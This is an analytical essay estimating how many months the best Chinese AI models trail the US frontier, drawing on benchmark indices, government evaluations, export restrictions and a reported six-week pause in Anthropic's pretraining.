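Epoch's four-month estimate may be too low, because a lab that is trying to catch up can prepare for the public tests used to judge its model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found "some brittleness" in K3 and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

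K3's results in mathematics support that suspicion. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also found that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on preliminary cybersecurity tests, including the development of exploits, which are programs that attack software weaknesses.

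Another possible explanation besides tuning is that Moonshot put more of its post-training into coding and office work, where it has paying customers. Either way, K3 is close to the frontier in some areas and far behind in others, which helps explain why estimates based on different tests disagree so much. A customer who builds websites and a government worried about cyberattacks could reasonably differ widely on how far behind it is.

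A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. Some risks depend on whether a model has passed a certain level of capability, however far ahead the frontier may be.

According to thezvi, K3's benchmark results all come from its highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. On AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 even though its price per token was lower. K3's lag would probably be longer if every model had the same amount of time for each task.

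All these tests also leave out unreleased models. Epoch points out that American labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If an American lab has a private model three months ahead of its public one, that adds three months to the gap between the labs. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, including GLM-5.5, so how far the gap between labs differs from the gap between released models depends on how long each side holds its models back.

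Benchmarks can also overstate the abilities of the leading models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A lag of about six months for the best Chinese models in late 2026 fits this evidence reasonably well. K3's lag of four to five months on the ECI probably underestimates the gap, because of the problems with public tests and effort. CAISI's eight-month estimate is for an older, weaker model.

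### What delays would do to the gap in 2027

Until a better Chinese model comes out, the lag by date grows by one month every month. A model released six months late, and no better than planned, is six months further behind at release than it would have been on time. If Kimi K4 would have been four months behind with a January 2027 release, as K3 was at its release, it would be ten months behind with a July release.

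But that would be Moonshot's lag, and China's lag depends on the best model from any Chinese lab. On August 2, 17 days after K3 came out, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 156.4 on the ECI. Its score and K3's both fall between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. So without K3, China's lag by date on August 2 would still have been five months.

The delay to GLM-5.5 could matter even less. GLM-5.2 was five points below K3, and GLM-5.5's release date affects China's lag only if it beats Kimi K3.1 Pro and becomes the best Chinese model. In that case, each month of delay lengthens the lag by as much as a month until GLM-5.5 is released.

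But the restrictions affect several Chinese labs at once, so a shared slowdown is the more serious possibility. The table starts from a six-month lag at the end of 2026 and assumes that Chinese models would normally improve as fast as the frontier. This assumption roughly matches recent progress, since the best Chinese ECI score rose by about 13 points in the year to July 2026.

| Chinese progress from January to June 2027 | Lag by date at the end of June | Gap in points | Gap if the whole US frontier loses six weeks |
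|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at its usual pace | 6 months | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Slows by a quarter | 7.5 months | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Slows by half | 9 months | 10.5 | 8.9 |
| No better model appears | 12 months | 14.0 | 12.4 |

China's rate of progress would halve if every Chinese lab took twice as long between releases and improved by the usual amount each time. That assumption is pessimistic because it applies Moonshot's worst case to all of them. Labs with plenty of chips in China, such as Alibaba, would probably slow less. A lag of seven or eight months by mid-2027 seems more likely if the restrictions hold.

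The points columns are based on the assumption that the frontier rises by a steady 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 was about six points above that trend, so the real gap may be larger. If the frontier keeps gaining 27 points a year, a nine-month lag would mean a gap of about 20 points.

American labs could also slow down. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues.

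This delay would not change the lag by date in mid-2027, because a Chinese model released then would probably match a frontier model from 2026, whose release date is already fixed. The delay could affect the lag only later, once Chinese models match the model that Anthropic delayed.

The gap in points could shrink sooner. At the normal rate of 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 14 × 6 ÷ 52 = 1.6 points, the difference between the last two columns of the table. This is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that every leading American lab loses six weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index, so OpenAI can keep advancing the frontier while Anthropic waits. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

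A longer pause by all American labs would give China more time to catch up, but it might also slow China down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese labs develop with their own chips, people and data from those they get from the United States, for example through distillation. If half of China's progress came from new American models, and that half stopped during a six-week pause, Chinese labs would gain 0.8 points on the frontier instead of 1.6. In practice, they could keep learning from existing American models for a while, unless safeguards against distillation stopped them.
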